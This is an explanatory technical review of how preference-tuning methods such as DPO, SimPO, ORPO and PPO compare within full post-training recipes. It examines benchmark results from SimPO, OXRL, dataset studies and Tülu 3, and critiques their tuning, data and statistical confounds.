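# Testing preference methods inside complete multi-stage post-training recipes

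## How are preference methods usually compared, and how stable are the rankings?

A pretrained language model can continue a text, and developers turn it into an assistant through further stages of training, called post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning often follows. Developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and train the model to favour the chosen response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduced the computation this stage requires because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Researchers have since proposed dozens of alternative losses, usually reporting that the new loss outperforms those it is compared with.

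### The usual test

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, ran one of the fuller tests of this kind. Their starting point was a complaint about DPO. DPO gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the implicit reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally the SFT model itself) and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, falls as the chosen response $y_w$ gains on the rejected response $y_l$. But a model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference model in sight. After DPO training, Meng and colleagues found, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore drops the reference model, scores a response by its average log-probability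 per token, and adds a target margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Meng and colleagues tested the SimPO loss from four starting models. For the two "Base" settings, they lightly tuned the pretrained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with one epoch of SFT on UltraChat, an open set of about 200,000 chats. They then trained on UltraFeedback, an open preference dataset with ratings by GPT-4. For the two "Instruct" settings, they started from the finished chat models that Mistral and Meta had released and used only UltraFeedback's prompts. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a small ranking model, PairRM, picked the best and worst as the pair. Meng and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had stopped at SFT or had also applied reinforcement learning to these models, so they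 called them SFT models for simplicity. SimPO's evidence therefore did not come only from weak starting points, but none of the four settings included a further training stage after SimPO.

Preference methods were compared mainly by chat win rates. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the model's answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled version of the score corrects for such judges' preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 queries, which are more technical, and compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. Meng and colleagues also used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, but found that it hardly separated the methods.

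| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: start / DPO / SimPO | Arena-Hard: start / DPO / SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 / 15.1 / 21.5 | 1.3 / 10.4 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 / 26.8 / 32.1 | 12.6 / 16.3 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 / 18.2 / 22.0 | 3.3 / 15.9 / 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 / 40.3 / 44.7 | 22.3 / 32.6 / 33.8 |

These figures are the source of SimPO's headline claims that it beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Both of these largest leads came from lightly tuned models. On Arena-Hard, the lead for Llama shrank from 7.5 points to 1.2 when training began from the Instruct model instead of the Base model, and the 95% intervals for the Instruct results overlap (30.3 to 34.8 for DPO, 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO). However, the length-controlled lead for Llama on AlpacaEval 2 was slightly larger from the Instruct model.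 The intervals also reflect only the sampling of questions, not the variation between training runs.

Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines more carefully than was common. They searched four learning rates for every method, because the best rate differed between losses, and warned that earlier papers had probably undertuned their baselines. Even so, they searched only three settings of the other hyperparameters for DPO, compared with twelve for SimPO. They reported that many DPO variants had no advantage over standard DPO once every method was tuned.

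Even within this one paper, the ranking of methods changes with the setting and the measure. CPO, a loss without a reference model that adds an SFT term, clearly trailed DPO on Mistral-Base but had the highest Arena-Hard score on Mistral-Instruct, 22.6, perhaps partly because its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's. The ranking changes more when the measure is mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the Llama-3-Base SFT model scored 46.3. SimPO, which ranked first on chat, lowered that to 31.5, the second-lowest result of nine methods. ORPO, which also combines an SFT term with a preference term, was ten points behind SimPO on chat but ranked first on GSM8K with 50.0. The chat and GSM8K results therefore favor opposite choices of loss for a general assistant. The developers of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe (the full set of data, training stages and settings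 that turns a pretrained model into an assistant), tested SimPO on a much stronger SFT model but adopted a length-normalized variant of DPO.

### One framework, one task, four model sizes

Comparing methods across papers is even worse, because each team uses its own models, data, code and evaluation. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tries to remove these differences with OXRL, a framework that implements 51 post-training algorithms on shared code for loading models, feeding data, distributing training and scoring results. Two runs on the same pairs therefore differ only in the loss. The study's roughly 240 runs cover eight algorithms on models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (not every algorithm at every size), a sweep of 20 DPO variants at 1.5 billion, and a set of ablations.

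All runs started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct, a family of already post-trained models from Alibaba. The training data came only from GSM8K. Li built the preference pairs from the models' own attempts at its 7,473 training problems, and the SFT runs used its reference solutions. The main test was GSM8K's 1,319 held-out problems, with credit only for the exact answer in the prescribed form.

The sweep ran each of the 20 variants with five random seeds. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. Comparing the other 19 variants against it would fairly often produce a false winner by chance, so Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.26%. No variant beat DPO at that threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 38.2%, 11.5 points worse than DPO.

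This is useful evidence against the view that better losses have brought steady progress, but it is weaker than "zero of twenty" suggests. ORPO averaged 53.9%, a lead of 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, and DPOP, another variant, led by 3.9 points, yet neither passed the strict significance threshold. Li puts the design's power at 80% for differences of one point or more, but that cannot be right if an observed lead of four points fails the test. With five runs per variant and this threshold, the design can detect severe failures and very large gains, but it cannot rule out gains of two to four points, which a developer would want. The spread between runs is also hard to interpret, because a seeding bug that Li discovered caused 12 of the 20 variants to each end with the same training loss on all five seeds.

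SimPO's defeat also needs a qualification. Li writes that the sweep used each method's published default settings, but it ran SimPO with $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, whereas Meng and colleagues had used $\beta$ of 2.0 or 2.5. In SimPO's loss, the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is the gap in average log-probability at which the sigmoid reaches its midpoint. In the four original settings this ratio is between 0.12 and 0.8, so the midpoint is reached when the chosen response's tokens are, on geometric average, between 1.1 and 2.2 times as probable as the rejected response's. With Li's values the ratio is 5 and the factor is about 148. No sensible pair of answers to a word problem will differ that much, so the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart at nearly full strength long after the model has learned the preference. The 11.5-point result therefore comes from a setting that Meng and colleagues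 never used, and it is weak evidence against the loss itself.

### Does model size turn the ranking over?

The most striking result in OXRL is how much the ranking of offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, changed with model size. From best to worst, the order at 1.5 billion parameters was SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO. At 7 billion it was SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SFT, with SimPO scoring 85.8%. (IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and KTO learns from single good-or-bad labels.) Li attributes this "complete ranking inversion" to model scale. If that is right, it casts doubt on most published comparisons, including many within academic budgets. However, an appendix gives a second set of scores, using a more flexible extraction rule that accepts answers outside the prescribed form, and the two sets do not show the same change between model sizes.

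| Method | 1.5B strict / flexible | 3B strict / flexible | 7B strict / flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 / 55.6 | 18.0 / 44.3 | 76.4 / 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 / 49.8 | 16.5 / 42.9 | 83.9 / 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 / 52.3 | not run | 81.4 / 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 / 51.2 | not in this comparison | 80.2 / 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 / 43.1 | 6.9 / 40.6 | 85.8 / 81.0 |

(These are the original runs. After Li repaired the seeding, the strict means at 1.5 billion were 54.4 for SFT, 49.1 for DPO and 38.7 for SimPO.)

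Under flexible extraction, SimPO is fourth of five at 7 billion parameters, four points behind DPO and barely ahead of SFT. Its rise to first place under strict scoring is due to answer format. Li's discussion attributes the inversion to formatting, but the abstract and the practical advice (prefer SimPO at 7 billion and above) rest on the strict scores. Even the formatting explanation is complicated, because a strict score can exceed a flexible one when a model gives its answer in the right form and then keeps writing other numbers, which few users would want. SFT falls from first to last under both scoring methods. This may be because a 7-billion-parameter model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has little to learn from imitating GSM8K's reference solutions.

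The results at 3 billion parameters, which should have linked the small and large scales, are the least trustworthy in the study. The untouched Qwen model scored 10.7%, well below the 31.2% of the smaller Qwen model, because its answers rarely had the required form; with flexible extraction it scored 62.9%. SFT and DPO appeared to improve the model by the strict measure, but by the flexible measure all three methods in the table made it worse, by 19 to 22 points. After the repair, DPO had two seeds, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%, while SFT, KTO and SimPO had only one each.

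Li uses the same results to argue that scale, not the training technique, caused the inversion. Li trained the smaller models by full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, but trained the 7-billion-parameter model only with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so size and technique changed together. To separate them, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO at 3 billion parameters under both techniques, found almost no difference between the techniques, and concluded that the jump at 7 billion must come from size. The abstract describes this as confirmation by a 2×2 factorial experiment, but one of the four cells, full fine-tuning at 7 billion, is empty because it did not fit on the hardware. The 3-billion result is weak evidence about LoRA's effect at 7 billion, and it was measured on scores that formatting had pushed close to the floor. The learning rate may also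 have mattered, since it was the same for both techniques although practitioners usually give LoRA a higher one. Li credits scale for DPO's 68-point rise between the two sizes, but the untrained model rose by 65 points between the same sizes.

Sampling error matters here as well. On 1,319 questions, a score near 85% has a standard error of about one point, and at 7 billion parameters each method effectively has one run, because the seeding bug made the repeats identical. SimPO's strict lead over DPO is 2.0 points, which is suggestive at best. The work has a single author, who has released the code, settings and raw outputs, so other groups could check it at modest cost. Until someone runs the missing condition, the defensible conclusion is that rankings differed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in this set-up, for reasons that remain unknown.

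OXRL's results on other tasks are more robust. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same five models were only 0.54 points apart, between 26.5% and 27.0%. Li reports that the ranking inverts here too, with SimPO rising to second place, but with 5,000 problems the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the spread was 0.47 points, and no trained model's average differed from the untrained model's by more than 0.3 points. At 7 billion parameters, the spread on the general benchmarks was 0.71 points. Brief training on one kind of problem therefore produced large differences between the methods on that kind of problem and very small differences elsewhere. Much of the GSM8K spread may reflect the form of the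 answers rather than mathematical ability.

This evidence is useful for a complete post-training recipe, but only in a limited way. Because Li started from Instruct models, the study shows that preference losses can still raise a narrow score on a model that has already been through post-training. DPO, for example, added 8.0 points at 7 billion parameters. The study also shows that the size of such a gain, and which loss wins, can depend on how the scorer reads the answer. But the preference pairs came from one mathematics dataset, whereas a recipe mixes chat, code, instruction-following and safety data in its preference stage, and Li did not test code, instruction following or safety. Most importantly, the runs end with the preference stage, so they do not show whether one loss's advantage over another would remain after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for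 its own answers and which follows preference tuning in many recipes.

### How much depends on the data

Li's advice is to stop refining losses and look elsewhere, and the preference data are an obvious place. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, turned the usual design around: they held the loss and its settings fixed and exchanged the dataset. Their main comparison began with two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each of which they had first put through SFT on the Tülu 3 SFT data. They then ran DPO with each of five open preference datasets and scored the results on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code. (One of the five has the name ORPO, like the loss, but here it is only a collection of pairs.)

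| Preference data | Llama, average | Qwen, average | Llama, instruction following (IFEval) | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 57.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 67.2 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.1 | 58.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 59.2 |
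| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 70.7 |

With the same loss, the preference stage improved Llama by between 0.1 and 3.9 points, depending on the preference pairs. The choice of pairs mattered more on single skills. Tülu 3's pairs raised instruction following by almost eight points, while UltraFeedback's lowered it by one. The code pairs gave the largest gain on HumanEval but lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by ten points. UltraFeedback supplied the prompts or the pairs for all four of SimPO's main settings. A team that tests a new loss only on UltraFeedback is using data that improved Llama by 1.3 points across broad skills with DPO, compared with 3.9 for the best pairs.

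Two features of the design favor the winning dataset, Tülu 3. The datasets differ in size as well as quality, and Djuhera and colleagues did not equalize their sizes. The Tülu 3 preference pairs also belong to the same recipe as the SFT data used to train both starting models, which could give them an advantage. Still, the top three datasets (Tülu 3, ORPO, UltraFeedback) ranked in the same order for both model families, though the last two swapped places. Size alone does not explain the result, because the team also built UltraMix, a mixture of all five sources that is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set, and they report that it performs better on key benchmarks.

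Mislabelled pairs probably explain part of the difference between datasets. Djuhera and colleagues scored each response with an independent reward model, a model trained to predict human preference. In the four general datasets, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs will be reward model errors, and some will be near ties. But if roughly a fifth of the labels are wrong, a loss that tolerates bad labels will look good on one dataset and ordinary on another.

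This study never varies the loss, so it cannot by itself support the claim that data matter more. A comparison in the *SimPO* paper comes closer. In an appendix added after the first release, Meng and colleagues returned to Llama-3-Instruct and used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the best and worst of the generated responses. The better labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, from 40.3% to 48.2%, whereas switching from DPO to SimPO on the old labels had added 4.4. DPO on the better labels therefore beat SimPO on the old ones. The differences between losses also narrowed. DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5% on the uncorrected win rate, and four methods scored within 1.5 points of each other on Arena-Hard: IPO (36.6), SimPO (36.5), DPO (35.2) and a length-regularized DPO variant (35.1). SimPO still led DPO by 5.5 points on the length-controlled win rate because its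 answers were shorter. Meng and colleagues concluded that a strong SFT model and high-quality data diminish the differences between algorithms, but the paper's headline figures are better known than this appendix.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) deliberately varied both method and data, combining five preference methods with several ways of supplying data for a domain without human labels. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then tested on summarizing news articles. With Reddit data in both the SFT and the preference stage, the win rate on news was 35% for ORPO, 38% for DPO, 51% for KTO and 59% for GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. When a larger teacher model supplied synthetic news data, all four scored between 78% and 83%. The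 change of data raised DPO's win rate by 40 points, while the four methods differed by about five points on the synthetic data. Part of that 40-point gain comes from imitating a stronger model, since SFT on the teacher's summaries with no preference stage reached 83%, the best result. The experiments also started from raw pretrained models, which have a lot to gain from any good data. The synthetic data also made the outputs much less varied.

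This evidence suggests that a ranking of losses on one dataset may not hold on another, and that the size of the gaps in SimPO's main table depends partly on the labels PairRM assigned. It does not show that the loss is irrelevant.

### How much SFT came before

Papers that compare preference methods also hold the starting model fixed, but it differs between recipes. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison for SFT datasets, also with the model and settings fixed and on 14 benchmarks. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.7. SFT raised this to 50.3 with the Tülu 3 mixture (0.94 million examples), 51.4 with SmolTalk (a more conversational mixture of about 1.1 million) and 47.7 with the older Orca data. The choice of SFT data therefore changed the starting point for preference training by up to 3.7 points, about as much as the best preference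 dataset added in the later study. On SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the three results were within about 3 points of each other.

Which SFT mixture is better depends on the skill. SmolTalk led on the general leaderboards, and Tülu 3's mixture led on code, by four points on HumanEval. A preference method that mainly improves code would therefore look more valuable after SmolTalk than after Tülu 3. This is an inference, because Djuhera and colleagues ran no preference stage here. The two studies also allow a rough check on noise, since both report an average score for a Llama model after SFT on the Tülu 3 data (50.3 and 50.1). Compared with that 0.2-point difference, the 0.1-point gain from the code pairs is negligible and HelpSteer's 0.4-point gain is small.

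The amount of SFT can also change which preference loss performs best. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, observe that general-purpose work, including the DPO, ORPO and SimPO papers, typically begins preference tuning after one or two epochs of SFT. They tested the effect of more SFT on vulnerability detection in C and C++ code. In this task, the model is given a flawed piece of code and its patched version, and gets credit only if it finds the flaw in the first and correctly reports its absence in the second. They trained Qwen3-4B by SFT on worked analyses from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, saved checkpoints over five epochs, and ran DPO and ORPO from the checkpoints.

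After one epoch of SFT, ORPO was ahead of DPO. Both methods improved with more SFT, but DPO improved faster and overtook ORPO. From the first-epoch checkpoint to the fifth, DPO's success rate rose by 34.9% in relative terms and ORPO's by 14.5%. In the final comparison, the SFT model scored 15.0%, ORPO 15.1% and DPO 16.9%. If those are the five-epoch models, the relative gains imply that ORPO scored about 13.2% and DPO about 12.6% after one epoch. ORPO's early lead would then be well under a point, which could be noise on 985 code pairs with no repeated training runs. DPO's later lead of 1.8 points is less likely to be noise.

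The rankings plausibly cross because ORPO's loss contains an SFT term, which helps a half-trained model but adds little to a well-trained one. ORPO barely improved the strong checkpoint. Li and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that ORPO depends less on the earlier stage than DPO does. But the difference in preference data could also explain the crossing. They sampled DPO's preference pairs from the SFT model itself and took ORPO's from the teacher, as is usual for each method. A better SFT model writes better pairs, so if they drew fresh pairs at each checkpoint, DPO's data improved along with its starting point while ORPO's stayed the same. Their DPO loss also averages over the tokens of each response, which standard DPO does not.

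The case is narrow, since it covers only one small model and one security task, scored by an LLM judge. But it goes against the assumption that makes the usual test attractive, that a loss which wins after a short SFT run will also win after a long one. Developers of a full recipe use a long SFT run, so a high ranking after a single epoch on UltraChat gives them a reason to try a method, but they would still need to measure the result on their own SFT checkpoint.

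## Which preference methods improved Tülu 3's strong SFT model?

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete recipe for turning Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models into assistants. It starts with SFT on about 940,000 examples, continues with preference tuning, and ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct. During development, the team judged each model by its average score on twelve benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction following, chat and safety. Only one of the twelve, AlpacaEval 2, is a chat test of the kind on which SimPO had beaten DPO. The SFT model already has many skills, so a preference method that improves chat but weakens other skills can lower the average.

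### Eleven runs on an early checkpoint

To choose a method, the team took an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7 (the finished 8-billion-parameter SFT model later averaged 60.6) and trained it on UltraFeedback in eleven ways. Two runs used SimPO and one used plain DPO. Two used PPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes new responses during training and a reward model, here also trained on UltraFeedback, scores them. The other six used length-normalized DPO, which keeps DPO's reference model but divides log-probabilities by response length, as SimPO does.

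| Method | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Average | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO (γ/β = 0.5) | 2 | 5e-7 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 | −3.9 |
| SimPO (γ/β = 0.3) | 10 | 5e-7 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 | −2.8 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 | −0.5 |
| PPO | 0.0325 | 1e-6 | 1 | 64 | 54.5 | −1.2 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 1e-6 | 1 | 64 | 55.5 | −0.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 32 | 56.1 | +0.4 |
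| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 | −0.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 55.7 | 0.0 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 | −8.9 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 53.4 | −2.3 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 32 | 57.3 | +1.6 |

Lambert and colleagues adopted length-normalized DPO after concluding that it works best. The choice was reasonable because no other method beat the starting checkpoint. But only two of the six length-normalized DPO runs beat the checkpoint, and another had the lowest score in the table. The six runs average 54.1, which is below the single run of plain DPO. If the team had tried only β = 5 for three epochs at the usual learning rate, it would have ranked length-normalized DPO (53.4) behind both plain DPO and PPO.

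Reducing the number of epochs from three to one, with no other changes, raised that configuration's score from 53.4 to 57.3. This 3.9-point difference is larger than the 2.1 points between the best length-normalized run and the only plain DPO run, and the team did not try plain DPO for one epoch. They also did not repeat any of the runs. SFT runs on the final 8B data that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.3 points, so the better PPO run's 0.2-point loss may be noise, and plain DPO's 0.5-point loss is only slightly larger than that variation.

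Scores followed a clearer pattern across settings than across methods. With length-normalized DPO at three epochs and a learning rate of 5e-7, the average rose steadily with β, from 46.8 at β = 2 to 55.7 at β = 15, which only matched the SFT model's score before preference training. A larger β generally keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. A lower learning rate and fewer epochs also limit how far the model moves, and both helped. PPO did better with the stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model. Plausibly, this checkpoint could learn something useful from UltraFeedback, but most of the settings moved it too far and damaged skills it already had. The published table gives only averages, which aren't enough to confirm this.

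Plain and length-normalized DPO were also not tested at comparable values of β. If both responses in a pair are 500 tokens long, length-normalized DPO with β = 5 has the same loss as plain DPO with β = 0.01. The plain DPO run used β = 0.1, which corresponds to 50 on the length-normalized scale, more than three times the highest value the team tried there. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Tülu 3's, had already tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot experiments on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset, and found that 0.01 worked best. Plain DPO was therefore run only once, with a β that had done worse than 0.01 in those experiments and for three epochs, which hurt length-normalized DPO.

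These runs are good evidence that settings from earlier papers may not transfer to a stronger SFT model and can make it worse. They are much weaker evidence about which loss is best.

Outside work gives length-normalized DPO some support. Djuhera and colleagues used it, on Lambert's recommendation, to compare preference datasets. (They describe the DPO objective as inherently length-normalized, which is true only of this variant.) UltraFeedback added 1.3 points to their Llama model, close to the 1.6 points gained by the best run here. But they never varied the loss, so their result doesn't show whether length-normalized DPO helps more than plain DPO.

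### Was SimPO the wrong method or the wrong test?

SimPO's result looks the most damaging to the method, because both runs lost several points after at most one epoch of training. The values of β and γ were also ordinary, since β = 2 and a γ/β ratio of 0.5 give γ = 1.0, which is inside the range Meng and colleagues had recommended for all their settings. However, Meng and colleagues had searched four learning rates, and Lambert and colleagues report SimPO at only one.

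The change of measure probably matters too, because a 20-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 adds only 1.7 points to an average of twelve benchmarks. If SimPO did improve chat on the Tülu 3 checkpoint, its scores on other benchmarks must have fallen substantially for the average to end up 2.8 to 3.9 points lower.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) found similar losses in an independent experiment on the previous generation of the recipe, which trained the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model on UltraFeedback. DPO improved every benchmark, though it lengthened the responses by 40–45%. SimPO scored more than 10% below DPO on GSM8K and more than 3% below it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. But starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO was among the few methods that clearly beat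 DPO on the accuracy benchmarks. The paper describes a "seesaw" in SimPO's publicly released checkpoint, which had the best AlpacaEval 2 score but did worse on other tests. That checkpoint was also trained on better data than plain UltraFeedback.

SimPO can improve a strong Tülu 3 model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports in an appendix that SimPO raised the finished 8B SFT model's average over eleven benchmarks, which did not include safety, by 5.2 points from 57.2. DPO gained about one point more on the same data. These SimPO runs used different preference pairs from Lambert's test and searched over four combinations of β and γ and two dataset sizes. The four combinations included both settings that had failed in Lambert's test, (2, 1.0) and (10, 3.0), but the appendix text does not identify the best one. Because the data and the SFT checkpoint had also changed, better tuning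 may not explain why SimPO worked here. The remaining evidence against SimPO is that it did modestly worse than DPO in two tests by closely related teams, along with signs from elsewhere that it does more harm to mathematics performance.

### PPO, online DPO and rejection sampling

Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO more carefully. To give both methods the same data, they trained PPO's reward model on one of their DPO preference mixes and took PPO's prompts from that mix. They varied PPO's learning-rate warm-up and its penalty for drifting from the reference model. PPO's average scores were slightly below DPO's.

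DPO and PPO used the same data in this comparison, but the team put more effort into DPO. It had built its preference mixes by running DPO repeatedly, whereas it trained PPO's reward model only once and did not try to improve it. Tuning a reward model is also difficult, because a high score on reward-model benchmarks does not reliably produce a better model after PPO. Lambert and colleagues accept that more computation or tuning might well have raised PPO's result. They chose DPO largely because PPO used about fourteen times as many node-hours. The experiment therefore does not show that online training cannot improve a strong SFT model.

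The Tülu 3 team also tried two methods that they left out of the recipe. One is online DPO, in which the current model writes two responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and the DPO loss is applied to the pair. They trained a general reward model for one epoch on about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, an open preference dataset, and for mathematics they trained it further on their own pairs. They then ran 200,000 episodes of online DPO on mathematics problems, starting from one of their DPO checkpoints. GSM8K scores improved little or not at all, and MATH scores fell, at the sampling temperatures and penalties they tried.

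The final RLVR stage also trains online on mathematics, but it uses an answer checker instead of the learned reward model. It raised the 8B model from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH. The reward model may therefore explain why online DPO failed, but the comparison does not establish this because the two experiments also differed in algorithm, prompts and starting checkpoint.

The other discarded method is rejection sampling. An initial model writes several new responses to each SFT prompt, a judge ranks them and the original response, and the best one becomes the new SFT example. The remaining responses can serve as preference pairs. The developers then run the whole pipeline again. Lambert and colleagues found the gains too small for the computation involved. Publicly available models often struggled to pick the best candidate, and including the original response among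 the candidates gave much better results than using only new ones. The team gives no scores for rejection sampling or online DPO and calls its exploration of both limited.

### How the team built its preference pairs

Most of the remaining work on the preference stage went into data. The pipeline extends UltraFeedback's. For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 22 and had each write a response. The pool ranged from GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 down to older models such as Falcon 7B. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and a randomly picked response with a lower mean became the rejected one.

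For some prompts, one of the two responses came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. Lambert and colleagues call these pairs on-policy, although the other response came from an outside model and the SFT model wrote its responses before preference training began. Using the same prompts, they compared pairs without a response from the SFT model, pairs that always had one, and a combination of the two. Including the SFT model's responses improved the average score, but the result appears only in a chart without printed values, so the size of the gain is unclear. The on-policy set makes up 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (7%) in the final 8B mix.

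In other experiments, adding pairs with new prompts improved scores on several benchmarks, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. The team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by recombining the four responses to each prompt. On average, the largest version did about as well as the smallest, and scores fell slightly on GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2 and DROP, a reading comprehension test. The number of pairs in a preference dataset can therefore be a poor measure of its value, because many pairs may share the same prompts.

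It is less clear whether the prompts should also be new to the model. Lambert and colleagues compared a sample of 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in SFT with unused prompts from the same sources, and the unused prompts did slightly better. The result was reversed for prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The best mix they report contained WildChat prompts from the SFT stage and averaged 62.27. A mix that added unused WildChat prompts to the same components averaged 61.55.

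The ranking of the mixes is uncertain because scores in the published mixing experiments range only from 60.54 to 62.27. The table also lists the same ingredients for the 62.27 mix and for another that scored 61.25. Either the two differed in some way the table doesn't show, or repeating the training can shift the score by a point, in which case most of the ranking would be noise.

The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models label the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then ran DPO on each model's labels.

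| Judge | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

All five averages lie within 0.7 points, and Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o mainly for convenience, price and speed. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, got a large gain from better labels, but they replaced a small ranking model with a much stronger one, while all five judges here were large general models or close relatives of them. Label quality may matter a lot up to some level and little beyond it. Ten thousand pairs may also be too few for better labels to make a clear difference.

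### Pairs for particular skills

The team also tried to improve individual skills through preference training. For SFT, they had prompted GPT-4o with "personas", short descriptions of imaginary people, to generate varied problems. They now used personas to build preference pairs for mathematics, code and precise instruction following. The mathematics and code pairs did not improve their target benchmarks, and each slightly lowered the overall average. Only the instruction-following pairs helped, so they were the only persona pairs in the final 8B mix.

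To build the pairs that worked, the team started with a prompt that carried explicit constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs, and a response that met them. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompt to loosen one constraint, and a response to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original. The rejected response is therefore usually a sensible answer that breaks one known constraint. About 20,000 such pairs clearly raised scores on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions.

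A more obvious approach did less well. The team added constraints to existing prompts, generated pairs through the usual pipeline with GPT-4o's ratings, and used a program to discard pairs whose chosen response broke a constraint. This cut more than 66,000 pairs to about 26,000 and improved IFEval by only one point, with a slightly lower average. The filter ensures that the chosen response meets the constraint, but the rejected response may meet it too, in which case the model can't learn about the constraint from that pair. The persona pairs are designed so that the two responses differ on exactly that point. Lambert and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and they did not test it by filtering the ordinary pairs for rejected responses that break the constraint.

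Adding even the successful pairs to the best mix lowered its average from 62.27 to 61.99. The final 8B mix has essentially these ingredients, so the team accepted a slightly lower average for better instruction following. For the 70B model, they left out the persona pairs and included the unused WildChat prompts that had seemed to hurt at 8B. They ran most of the mixing experiments only at 8B, and the differences between the two final mixes show that not all of the results carried over to 70B.

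### From UltraFeedback to the final mix

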